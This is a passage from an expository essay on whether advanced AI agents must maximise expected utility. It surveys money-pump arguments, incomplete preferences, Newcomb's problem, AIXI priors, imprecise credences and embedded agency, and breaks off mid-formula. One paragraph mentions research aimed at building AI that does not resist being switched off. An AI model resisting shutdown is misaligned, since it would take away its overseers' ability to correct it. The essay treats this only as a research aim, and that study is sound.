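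*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes building AI systems that deliberately break this axiom. They would treat some acts as forbidden whatever good they might do, but would disregard sufficiently small risks of committing one. In the paper's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If chamber 1 is loaded, firing would kill her, but holding fire would let many other people die. If another chamber is loaded, firing would only frighten her. If Ronnie knew whether chamber 1 was loaded, he would hold fire either way. Because he doesn't know, he can disregard the 1% risk of killing her and fire, for the sake of the people he might save.

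Barrington argues that such systems would not behave irrationally and that their environment would not push them to become maximisers. However, Ronnie seems vulnerable to a version of the die pump. He would pay a little not to find out whether chamber 1 is loaded, even though he could find out for free and fire anyway. How much he loses depends on how often he meets someone who charges to keep him ignorant.

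Completeness is one of the theorem's four axioms, and Gustafsson's arguments for the other three (full transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that the theorem needs) all assume it. Without assuming completeness, he can still rule out cyclic preferences, including cycles in which some of the steps are ties. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires only that preferences contain no such cycles.

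### Options the agent can't compare

An agent can lack a preference between two things because it is indifferent between them or because it can't compare them. If it is indifferent, adding any small bonus to one makes the agent prefer that one. If it can't compare them, it may still have no preference after the bonus is added. Suppose an agent owns a painting (A) and could have a violin (B) instead. Let A− be the painting with a dollar less in the bank. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them.

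No utility function fits these preferences. As *Why Not Subagents?* explains with another example, if "no preference" meant equal utility, then A and B would have the same utility, and so would B and A−. A and A− would then have the same utility too, but the agent prefers A to A−.

The agent might trade A for B and then B for A−, since in each trade it doesn't prefer what it gives up to what it gets. It would then have its original painting and one dollar less. But it doesn't have to make the second trade, and if it keeps the violin, the exploiter has only exchanged one object for another.

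Gustafsson therefore constructs a series of offers that does force the loss. Again, accepting any offer ends the dealing, and an agent that refuses them all keeps its painting:

1. Pay $1 and keep the painting.
2. Pay $2 and keep the painting.
3. Swap the painting for the violin.
4. Swap the painting for the violin and pay $1.

The agent might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so refusing the third is risky. It could leave the agent with the violin less a dollar, which is worse than the violin, and it can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the violin. A cautious agent therefore takes the violin at the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the painting less $2 and the violin, and the agent might choose either. So refusing the first offer might leave it with the painting less $2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to the painting less $1, which is why it pays the dollar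 at the first offer.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule that avoids the loss. Under the rule, an agent never takes an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The agent can safely refuse the free violin at the third offer, because it won't then pay a dollar for it at the fourth. It can also safely refuse to pay $1 to keep its painting at the first offer, because it won't then pay $2 to keep it. It ends up with either the painting or the violin and pays nothing.

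Thornley also showed that following the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule would force it to act against a preference if it excluded Y for being worse than X and left only Z, which the agent likes less than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that knew this choice was coming wouldn't have turned down X. If the agent doesn't know what is coming, Thornley would blame any loss on its ignorance, not its preferences.

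Sami Petersen formalised a rule of this kind in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has the agent compare whole plans instead of single trades. Petersen set out conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences avoids courses of action that it can foresee will leave it worse off. He also distinguishes an agent whose preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss from one that never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The second condition is stronger, since the agent that might trade its way from A to A− meets only the first.

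Gustafsson had already considered, in his book, the idea of keeping to a plan whenever one doesn't prefer to abandon it. He objects that the past shouldn't matter. By the fourth offer, the agent can no longer get the violin for free. It doesn't prefer its painting to the violin minus a dollar, so it is hard to say why choosing the violin would be irrational.

He may be right about what rationality requires, but the coherence argument is a prediction about how agents will behave, and a machine can follow a rule that rationality doesn't require. A designer has a reason to build the rule in, because remembering the options it has turned down takes the machine a little memory and saves it money.

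### A fixed price for a vanishing risk

Continuity is the axiom with the weakest support. Let A now be an ordinary day, A− the same day with a penny less, and C something terrible. An agent violates continuity if it prefers A− to every gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is:

A ≻ A− ≻ pA + (1 − p)C, for every p above 0 and below 1.

(X ≻ Y means that the agent strictly prefers X to Y.) As Bales points out, this agent will pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether the risk is 10%, 1% or 0.01%. It will pay the same however small the risk is. When the risk is tiny, the agent will nearly always have paid for protection it didn't need, but it isn't certain to lose, because the penny might have saved it from C. Gustafsson accepts that his argument for continuity is only "almost" a money pump.

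Bales doubts that every advanced system would avoid this behaviour. A system designed to promote wellbeing might count the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so give something up to avoid any chance of it. That wouldn't make it easy to swindle. If somebody promised it an infinite reward for £100, it would have to consider whether the money might do more good elsewhere, especially as the person could be lying.

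Giving up continuity changes the theory less than giving up completeness would. Mathematicians have developed versions without continuity, in which the agent ranks options by one expected value and breaks ties with a second. Bales also suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as nobody claims that the risk of exploitation justifies it.

### Is there a coherence theorem?

Thornley's main claim was that the first premise of the coherence argument, as people usually state it, is false. Writers on AI often say that theorems have established this premise, and he went through the theorems they cite.

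| Result | What it says | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage | An agent that obeys the axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility | Nothing about dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | If your credences break the laws of probability, you will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | Nothing about which preferences you must have |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Nothing about preferences or losses |
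| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | Assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive |

The last comes closest, but it doesn't cover an agent that can't compare a painting with a violin. Money pumps connect violations of the axioms with losses, but they aren't theorems about all agents, because they rely on assumptions about how an agent chooses, such as that it ignores options it has turned down. Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro set out to derive expected utility from the avoidance of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and treated the absence of circular preferences as if it were a full ranking.

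Shah disagreed and offered a small theorem. If an agent can state how much it would pay to move from any situation to any other, and no round trip ever costs it money, then its preferences can't run in a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only circular preferences, which is far less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah himself noted that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every swap.

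Shah also objected that the dispute is about words. He argued that anyone who describes a theorem in ordinary English leaves out some of its conditions, so a writer who doesn't mention completeness hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Thornley answered that mentioning it would have taken only a few extra words, and that the claim is false without it. By the end of the exchange, Shah thought that they agreed about the mathematics and differed only over whether anyone had made a serious error. They also agreed that nobody can use coherence theorems to show that AI is dangerous without a separate reason to expect it to have goals.

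Whether advanced agents will have complete preferences matters more than the verbal dispute, and no theorem on the list settles it. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how advanced systems behave, but he doesn't argue for this in detail.

### Trading the gaps away

Even an agent that nobody can exploit may have a reason to fill in its missing preferences. We can picture it as a committee of two members, each with an ordinary utility function, that acts only when both agree. Where they disagree, the committee has no preference. Tomorrow a coin toss will decide which of two offers it receives. One would raise the first member's utility by 3 and lower the second's by 1, and the other would do the reverse.

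If the members wait for the offer, one of them will veto it and both will get nothing. If they agree today to accept whichever offer arrives, each can expect 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. After that bargain, the committee acts as if it were maximising the sum of the two members' utilities, which ranks every option. *Why Not Subagents?* is part of a discussion about whether bargains like this would lead agents with incomplete preferences to complete them.

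An agent that compares whole plans, as Petersen's does, can get the same benefit by planning to accept either offer. But it then behaves tomorrow as the committee does after its bargain. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* made a similar complaint about "trammelling", the process by which an agent's choices narrow until it acts as if its preferences were complete. On this view, Petersen's rule makes all the trammelling happen at the first step rather than preventing it.

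This matters to researchers who hope to use incomplete preferences to build an AI system that doesn't resist being switched off. If the system has no preference about when it is switched off, it may have no reason to interfere, and the researchers don't want its other decisions to give it one.

However, the bargain doesn't determine exactly how much weight each member's utility gets. The committee's behaviour is consistent with equal weights, but also with giving the second member's utility anywhere from a third to three times the weight of the first's. Only a large number of foreseen choices would fix the weights precisely, and an agent that meets choices it hasn't planned for will still have gaps in its preferences.

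Another objection is that anyone who can build a capable agent with incomplete preferences could build an equally capable one with complete preferences, probably more simply. This may well be true, since the builder can usually fill the gaps by choosing a ranking and sticking to it. That gives engineers a reason to prefer complete preferences, but it doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences would perform worse.

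Francis and Gustafsson discuss a further difficulty that gambles create for incomplete preferences in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two closed boxes holds the painting and which holds the violin, and somebody adds a dollar to the left box. According to one principle, the agent must prefer the left box, because it offers the same chance of each object plus a dollar. According to another, the agent may take the right box, because however the coin lands, the agent won't end up with something it likes less than what was in the other box.

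Both principles sound reasonable, but only the first does well over time. An agent that takes the right box a hundred times will own about as many paintings and violins as one that takes the left, and will be $100 poorer. An agent could learn from this to take the left box without ever forming a preference between paintings and violins.

### Would anyone exploit the agent?

Bales divides the coherence argument into three premises. The first, *exploitability*, is that an agent that violates any one of the axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees a loss. The second, *avoidance*, is that artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI with cognitive abilities at least roughly comparable to ours, will not be exploitable. The third, *informativeness*, is that knowing such a system acts as if it maximised expected utility would help us predict what it will do. Bales rejects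 all three. He argues that exploitability fails because an agent can violate the continuity axiom without accepting such trades, and that informativeness fails because any behaviour fits some utility function.

The argument that advanced AI systems will avoid being exploitable is that developers will work hard to make them competent, the market will favour the more competent ones, and AI will help to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should tend to remove that weakness.

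Bales replies that being exploitable harms a system only if someone exploits it. An exploiter would need to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means. If the system has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone who can get hold of that mineral can exploit the system this way. Most people who take advantage of others also do it by lying, using force or knowing more about the stock market. A system that obeys all four axioms is just as vulnerable to these methods, so a determined exploiter who couldn't take advantage of its preferences would use one of them instead.

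Conforming to the axioms also has drawbacks. The effort spent on making a system's preferences consistent could have gone into teaching it about finance, which might protect its money better. The calculations can require a lot of computing power. A system with circular preferences also may not want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, which the original system regards as paying for something worse.

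Bales also points out that some successful organisations can have circular preferences. Consider a company board choosing between three sites for a factory by majority vote:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose a company's board decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are then cyclic, although no member's are. Companies let their boards vote despite fierce competition, so either the danger of exploitation is small or voting has advantages that outweigh it. Changes of government can have a similar effect on a democracy's preferences.

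The example shows that circular preferences can survive competition, but boards may survive partly because they limit the damage. Most are reluctant to reopen a decision, which has much the same effect as Thornley's rule. An AI system that handled thousands of small transactions a day without this reluctance would have more opportunities to cycle through the same options.

Bales's argument is also strongest against losses that need an exploiter, whereas the hospital administrator loses lives without anyone exploiting them. Bales recognises that an agent can fall into a bad series of choices without anyone planning it, but thinks this would give the agent reason to avoid only the kinds of loss that are likely to arise naturally.

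### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace defends a weaker claim in the AI Impacts essay. She thinks the coherence arguments describe a pressure that makes some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. This pressure can act in three ways: an agent may notice and correct its own inconsistencies, the people or training processes that produce agents may remove such inconsistencies, or consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones.

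In one of her examples, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the one that cost $5. If the program wants its user to have money, it has a reason to change how it makes such decisions, and the user has a reason to change the program if it doesn't notice the problem.

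Grace expects such corrections to make an agent less wasteful but otherwise leave it much the same. For example, a creature that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on a figure like twelve. It is much less likely to develop a passion for one particular sequence of trades. She concludes that the pressure to be consistent also makes agents more goal-directed, because an agent that doesn't undo its own work has more effect on the world.

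She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still give inconsistent answers to the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, although engineers can sometimes achieve quickly what evolution has not. She also notes that the arguments may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

An agent is unlikely to face the same pressure to satisfy every axiom. One that trades often will repeatedly lose money through circular preferences and inconsistent prices, and whoever trains or owns it will see the losses. To exploit the Allais pattern, someone must arrange a two-stage lottery and charge for withdrawing an offer, which will happen much less often. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid sure losses by remembering what it has turned down, so the pressure to fill those gaps comes mainly from bargains like the committee's.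 Violating continuity never produces a sure loss.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on Thornley, Bales and Petersen to argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. It suggests building AI tools whose preferences are consistent within a particular task but can't be represented by a single utility function. The money pump arguments give the designers of such a tool, at most, a reason to check for wasteful trades in the situations where they expect to use it, and don't show that it would fail.

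Bales himself finds a modest version of the second premise plausible, on which developing more capable systems will push them closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often or where somebody might actually exploit them. Yudkowsky also concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He adds that if a machine is much more intelligent than we are, we may not be able to spot the mistakes it still makes, and so may have to treat it as coherent. But if we can't find a machine's mistakes, we may also be unable to work out which utility function its behaviour fits.

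## What must be settled before the formula picks an action?

Even if we know an agent's utility function and know that it maximises expected utility without mistakes, we may be unable to say what it will do. Two such agents with the same utility function and the same options can choose differently because they connect actions to outcomes in different ways or started with different credences. In some cases, the formula permits several actions or gives no answer.

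### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A woman is offered two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before she arrived, a predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and she knows all of this. We assume her utility is proportional to the money she gets.

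| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the action. If she takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it and filled the box. If she takes both, it has probably left the box empty.

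EU(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU(both) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

She therefore takes one box. Causal decision theory counts only the difference that her action makes. The predictor has already left, so her choice can't affect whether the opaque box is full. If her credence that it is full is q, then

EU(one box) = 1,000,000q

EU(both) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

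and taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

Both calculations maximise expected utility with the same utility function, but they use different interpretations of "the probability of this outcome if I do that". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, James Joyce proved a general representation theorem in 1999 that yields either theory, depending on how we interpret that probability. Axioms on preferences therefore don't determine which interpretation to use.

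Evidential theory recommends one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor is right with probability R, the theory recommends one box whenever 1,000,000R is more than 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000, which is when R is above 50.05%.

The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so usually leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, since anyone who took one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both. They also object to evidential theory with a case in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion, so evidential theory in its simplest form implies that a woman who would enjoy smoking should abstain, even though abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion. Some evidential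 theorists answer that her craving already gives her all the evidence that smoking would, so she may as well smoke. But *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) notes that an agent following this version of the theory would also take both of Newcomb's boxes.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) blames 57 years of disagreement over Newcomb's problem on a failure to ask how the predictor works. He argues that a moderately accurate predictor is possible today, using statistical patterns that link people's histories to their choices, and that someone facing it should take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, as some theories of mind imply, the chooser can't tell whether she is real or simulated.

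Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely and wants the real chooser to be rich. Taking one box then has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put in $1 million and a 50% chance of costing $1,000, so causal theory now recommends taking one box. A causal agent's choice therefore depends on what it believes about the mechanism, as well as on the payoff table and the predictor's accuracy.

The choice can also depend on when the agent learns of the problem. A causal agent who learns of it before the predictor examines her would bind herself to take one box, since doing so would cause the predictor to fill that box. Causal theory therefore advises its followers to stop following it in future problems of this kind, which Yudkowsky and Soares count against the theory. Some causal theorists accept the advice and see no contradiction in it, because they think it can be rational to make oneself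 into someone who will later act irrationally.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory instead. The agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. An accurate predictor computes the same function, as two calculators on opposite sides of the world can compute the same sum. She therefore supposes that its prediction would change along with her decision, and takes one box. The lesion doesn't compute the function, so she supposes that her decision would make no difference to it, and smokes. However, a function can't have a different output from the one it has, and imagining otherwise is like imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 isn't 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal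 theory.

The same disagreement arises without a predictor. Suppose two agents that reason in exactly the same way are in separate rooms, and each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1 million, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the other agent's choice in place of the prediction. Causal agents defect and get $1,000 each, while evidential and functional agents cooperate and get $1 million each.

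### AIXI and the starting credences

An agent that acts chooses much of the evidence it will see, so bad starting credences can stop it from ever finding out that it was wrong. For agents that only observe, it is reasonable to hope that differences in starting credences will matter less as evidence accumulates.

The clearest results concern AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. It is uncertain which environment it is in, and gives positive credence to every environment that a computer program could generate. Its prior is the set of credences it has before it observes anything. In the usual version, an environment whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight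 of 2 to the power −K, so simpler environments start out more probable.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. For an agent that only predicts, this matters little, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no such reassurance for AIXI. They assumed that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many possible actions and percepts (a percept is an observation with its reward), and that the weights on future rewards have a finite sum. Values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 too. Their theorem is as follows:

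For any computable policy π, any prior of AIXI's kind, and any positive number ε, there is another prior of the same kind under which π's action is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed π so far and the original prior gives π an expected future reward above ε.

The proof constructs an environment that behaves just as the original prior predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, the reward is zero for ever. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture of environments a weight of ε/2. (The weights only have to add up to 1 or less.)

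Let ε be 0.1, so the punishing environment has weight 0.5 and the original mixture has weight 0.05. Both predict the same observations for an agent that follows π, so experience never changes the ten-to-one ratio between them. The agent therefore assigns probability 10/11 to getting no further reward if it departs from π. Even if it would get the maximum reward in the remaining case, departing is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. Following π is worth more than 0.1, so the agent keeps following it and never learns that it would not have been punished for departing.

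Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third digit right, it earns a third of the possible reward, while tossing a coin would earn half. With the wrong prior, AIXI still follows π. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy, computable or not, is the only optimal one under some prior. Another prior makes all policies tie. Shah's construction can fit any behaviour by choosing the utility function. Here the rewards are fixed, but choosing the prior gives us nearly as much freedom.

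Such priors are hard to dismiss as contrived on the grounds that the language behind them is hard to translate to or from an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculated that a program in the ordinary language needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run in the bad one, which is four bits when ε is 0.1. Translating the other way takes more bits, but not many more if π is a simple policy. Any such test also has to start from a language that we already consider ordinary. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define a natural choice without one and found that his method had no solution.

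There are exceptions. If the agent predicts digits and cares only about the next reward, no threat to its later rewards can deter it. An agent that looks further and further ahead also learns to act well in certain environments where it can always recover from a mistake. Otherwise the usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to its credence in it, then acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true.

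To explore, the agent has to try actions that it believes will probably be disastrous. If the punishment for leaving π is real, a single experiment is enough to bring about the disaster. An agent that explores anyway also stops choosing the action with the highest expected utility on its own credences.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

AIXI's list of hypotheses includes programs that produce a few observations and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can find and remove them all. Such a hypothesis might assign a total probability of only 50% to the possible next observations, leaving the other 50% unassigned. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider two ways to treat the missing probability. We can treat it as the chance that the agent dies, or we can assume that something will happen but the hypothesis doesn't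 specify what.

The choice can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the hypothesis makes no further predictions. The agent multiplies the first reward by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on, so always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

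If missing probability means death, the agent has a 1/2 chance of collecting the first risky reward, a 1/4 chance of collecting the second, and so on. Always taking the risky action is then worth

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3

and the agent plays safe.

If missing probability means ignorance, we need a rule for averaging over what we don't know. Wyeth and Hutter use one that assumes the worst of the possible continuations. The smallest reward in this environment is 1, so the agent can count on at least 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total. It also gets an extra 1 each time the risky action succeeds, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Taking risks is now worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

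The two readings agree if the lowest possible reward is zero, since the worst continuation then gives the same reward as death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability corresponds to death. They also say that treating it as ignorance gives no particular reason to assume the worst.

### Credences that are sets of probabilities

Ordinary agents may also be unable to put a single number on their uncertainty. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in half of several hundred tosses has good grounds for a credence of 0.5 in heads. Someone who knows nothing about how a coin is weighted may also say 0.5, but only because they have no reason to give another number. Adam Elga has an example in which even that reasoning doesn't yield a number. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and the agent has to judge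 how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a model in which the agent's belief is a set of probabilities, such as every number from 0.2 to 0.8. Each action then has a range of expected utilities, so the instruction to choose the highest makes no sense without a further rule.

A common rule is maximality, which the forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* tentatively traces to Amartya Sen in 1970. The agent prefers one action to another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability distribution in the set. It may choose any action unless it prefers another one to it.

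Suppose an agent's probabilities for heads run from 0.2 to 0.8, and it can choose a bet that pays 10 on heads, a bet that pays 10 on tails, or 4 for certain. Each bet has an expected payoff between 2 and 8, depending on the probability used. Maximality permits all three choices because none has a higher expected payoff than another at every probability in the range.

Other rules narrow the choice in conflicting ways. A rule that compares worst cases picks the certain 4, because each bet could be worth as little as 2. A rule called E-admissibility permits an action only if it is best under at least one probability in the set. It permits every bet but excludes the certain 4, because at every probability in the set at least one bet is worth 5 or more.

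Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare these three rules in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* and note that all three reduce to expected utility maximisation when the set contains only one probability. Troffaes (2018) adds others in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, including one that compares best cases. An agent that follows any of these rules can claim to extend the theory faithfully.

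Elga argued that credences should be precise, using a case in which an agent knows it will be offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If the agent's set of probabilities for heads contains every value from 0 to 1, each bet's expected value ranges from −10 to 15. Maximality therefore permits the agent to refuse both bets, even though accepting both would guarantee a gain of 5.

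This case resembles the trades that could leave an agent with incomplete preferences worse off, and a similar remedy works. If the agent compares whole plans before the first offer, accepting both bets beats refusing both whatever the probability, so maximality rules out refusing both. It still permits the agent to take just one bet. Elga later acknowledged that some rules for imprecise credences forbid refusing both. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have argued that a rule can be acceptable even if it permits refusing both.

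Very wide sets of probabilities also make it hard to learn. If an agent's probabilities for a hypothesis cover everything from 0 to 1, they will still do so after almost any evidence, because every possible final probability can be reached from some sufficiently extreme starting one. A narrower set can shift with evidence. For example, if the range is 0.1 to 0.9 and the agent sees something a hundred times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, the range moves to about 0.92 to 0.999.

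*Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay defending imprecise beliefs, accepts that maximality can permit a very wide range of actions when the agent cares about distant consequences. It suggests choosing among them on other grounds, such as moral duties that don't depend on total welfare. An observer would then have to know those grounds to predict the agent's choice.

### Infinite expectations

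Precise credences don't guarantee an answer either. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The probability of this is 1/2ⁿ, so if utility is proportional to money, the expected utility of a ticket is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows past any limit. The player should give everything she owns for a ticket, although three tickets in four pay $4 or less.

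Bernoulli's view of money solves this version of the game. If the utility of a prize is the logarithm of its dollar value, a ticket is worth only as much as a guaranteed $4. But the problem returns if we raise the prizes so that their utilities, instead of their dollar values, double with each toss. We can do this whenever utility has no upper limit. The basic form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't impose a limit, because it covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

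Expected utility cannot rank options that all have infinite expected utility. A ticket to a game with infinite expected utility plus an extra dollar is worth no more than the ticket alone, and a 1% chance of getting the ticket is worth as much as a certain one. If an agent thinks every action carries some small chance of playing such a game, all its actions have the same infinite expected utility.

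Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that, under two conditions, no action of an agent like AIXI has a defined expected utility. First, the agent gives positive credence to every computable environment consistent with its observations. These credences can be tiny, but they must stay above some positive computable function. Second, the agent's utility function is unbounded, and its size keeps pace with some unbounded computable function. In 2009 he extended the result to whole policies, with some further assumptions.

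An expected utility sum can fail to converge because short programs can produce enormous numbers. Under the usual prior, a program that is 200 bits longer gets a weight about 10⁶⁰ times smaller. But 200 bits is only 25 characters of text, enough for an instruction to print a 1 followed by a billion zeros. Suppose an agent's utility grows with the number of happy people. As programs get longer, the populations of some worlds they describe grow far faster than the agent's credences in those worlds shrink, so the terms of the sum get larger instead of smaller. If some of those worlds are very good and others very bad, the total doesn't even approach plus or minus infinity.

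The simplest reply is to require bounded utility. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a utility function bounded so that the sum is always finite, and Leike and Hutter's rewards can't exceed 1. But a bound has implications that many people would reject. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, saving nobody scores 0, and saving a billion people scores 0.9. The agent would rather save a billion people for certain than take an 89% chance of saving any larger number, because the gamble can't score more than 0.89. If we set the bound high enough to avoid this, small probabilities can dominate again. An agent whose present situation scores one millionth would give it up for a 1 in 500,000 chance of the maximum. The axioms don't determine where the bound should lie between these extremes.

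A bound also doesn't ensure that there is a best action. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that doesn't discount later rewards and can press a button once, at any step t, for a reward of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 yields 0.9, and waiting until step 11 yields slightly more. The reward never reaches 1, but pressing a step later always yields more, and an agent that always waits gets nothing. Discounting the future solves this but builds impatience into what the agent wants.

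### Agents inside the world they model

In all these cases the agent had a list of actions and could ask what each would lead to. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that this is a large assumption for an agent that is part of the world it is reasoning about. The paper compares Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is acting in the real world. Alexei's actions are the buttons on the controller, and the game is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can compare what different presses would do. Emmy is part of the world she acts in. Her decision is another fact about that world, and she will make only one decision at a given moment.

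AIXI is in Alexei's position. It isn't computable, so the computable worlds on its list can't contain it. Emmy is smaller than her world and can't hold a complete model of it, so the truth isn't among her hypotheses, though many guarantees for learning agents assume that it is. There may also be a second robot running Emmy's program, as with the twins, and it isn't obvious whether "her action" is the movement of one robot or of both.

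Expected utility is harder to calculate when Emmy knows herself well. Suppose she cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If she is certain she will take the $5, her probability of taking the $10 is zero. In evidential decision theory, calculating the expected utility of taking the $10 requires dividing by that probability, so the result is undefined.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse than fail to get a result. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that knows its own source code and looks for proofs about what would happen if it took each bill. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Consider this statement:

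If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

If the statement had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5. That would make the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because the program wouldn't take the $10, and logicians count "if A then B" as true whenever A is false. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem, if a system of this kind can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, it can prove the statement itself. A proof therefore exists, and given enough time to search, the program finds it and takes the $5.

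The program's utility function is right and its reasoning contains no error. It goes wrong because it uses a logical conditional, "if I take the $10", to work out what would happen if it did. Searching for short proofs first helps in this simple case because the sensible answer has a short proof, but in a more complicated world the misleading proof may be shorter.

If an agent is uncertain about what it will do, the division by zero disappears, but the resulting estimates may be just as unhelpful. For example, a robot that almost always takes the left-hand path might believe it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it assumes that it is damaged and expects a terrible outcome, so it goes left. It may never discover that the right-hand path is better.

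Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent occasionally take every action at random, so that it can learn what the alternatives lead to. This can work for choices that recur, but if the agent faces a choice only once, it can't learn this way before it has to choose.

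## Which of many good plans will a search return?

Even if every plan has a definite expected utility that the agent can calculate, and some plan scores at least as high as all the others, we may be unable to say what the agent will do. Many plans can share the top score, and an agent that is short of time may stop at a plan that scores slightly less.

Let EU* be the highest expected utility of any available plan. The maximising plans are

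M = {x : EU(x) = EU*}

and the plans within a margin ε of the maximum are

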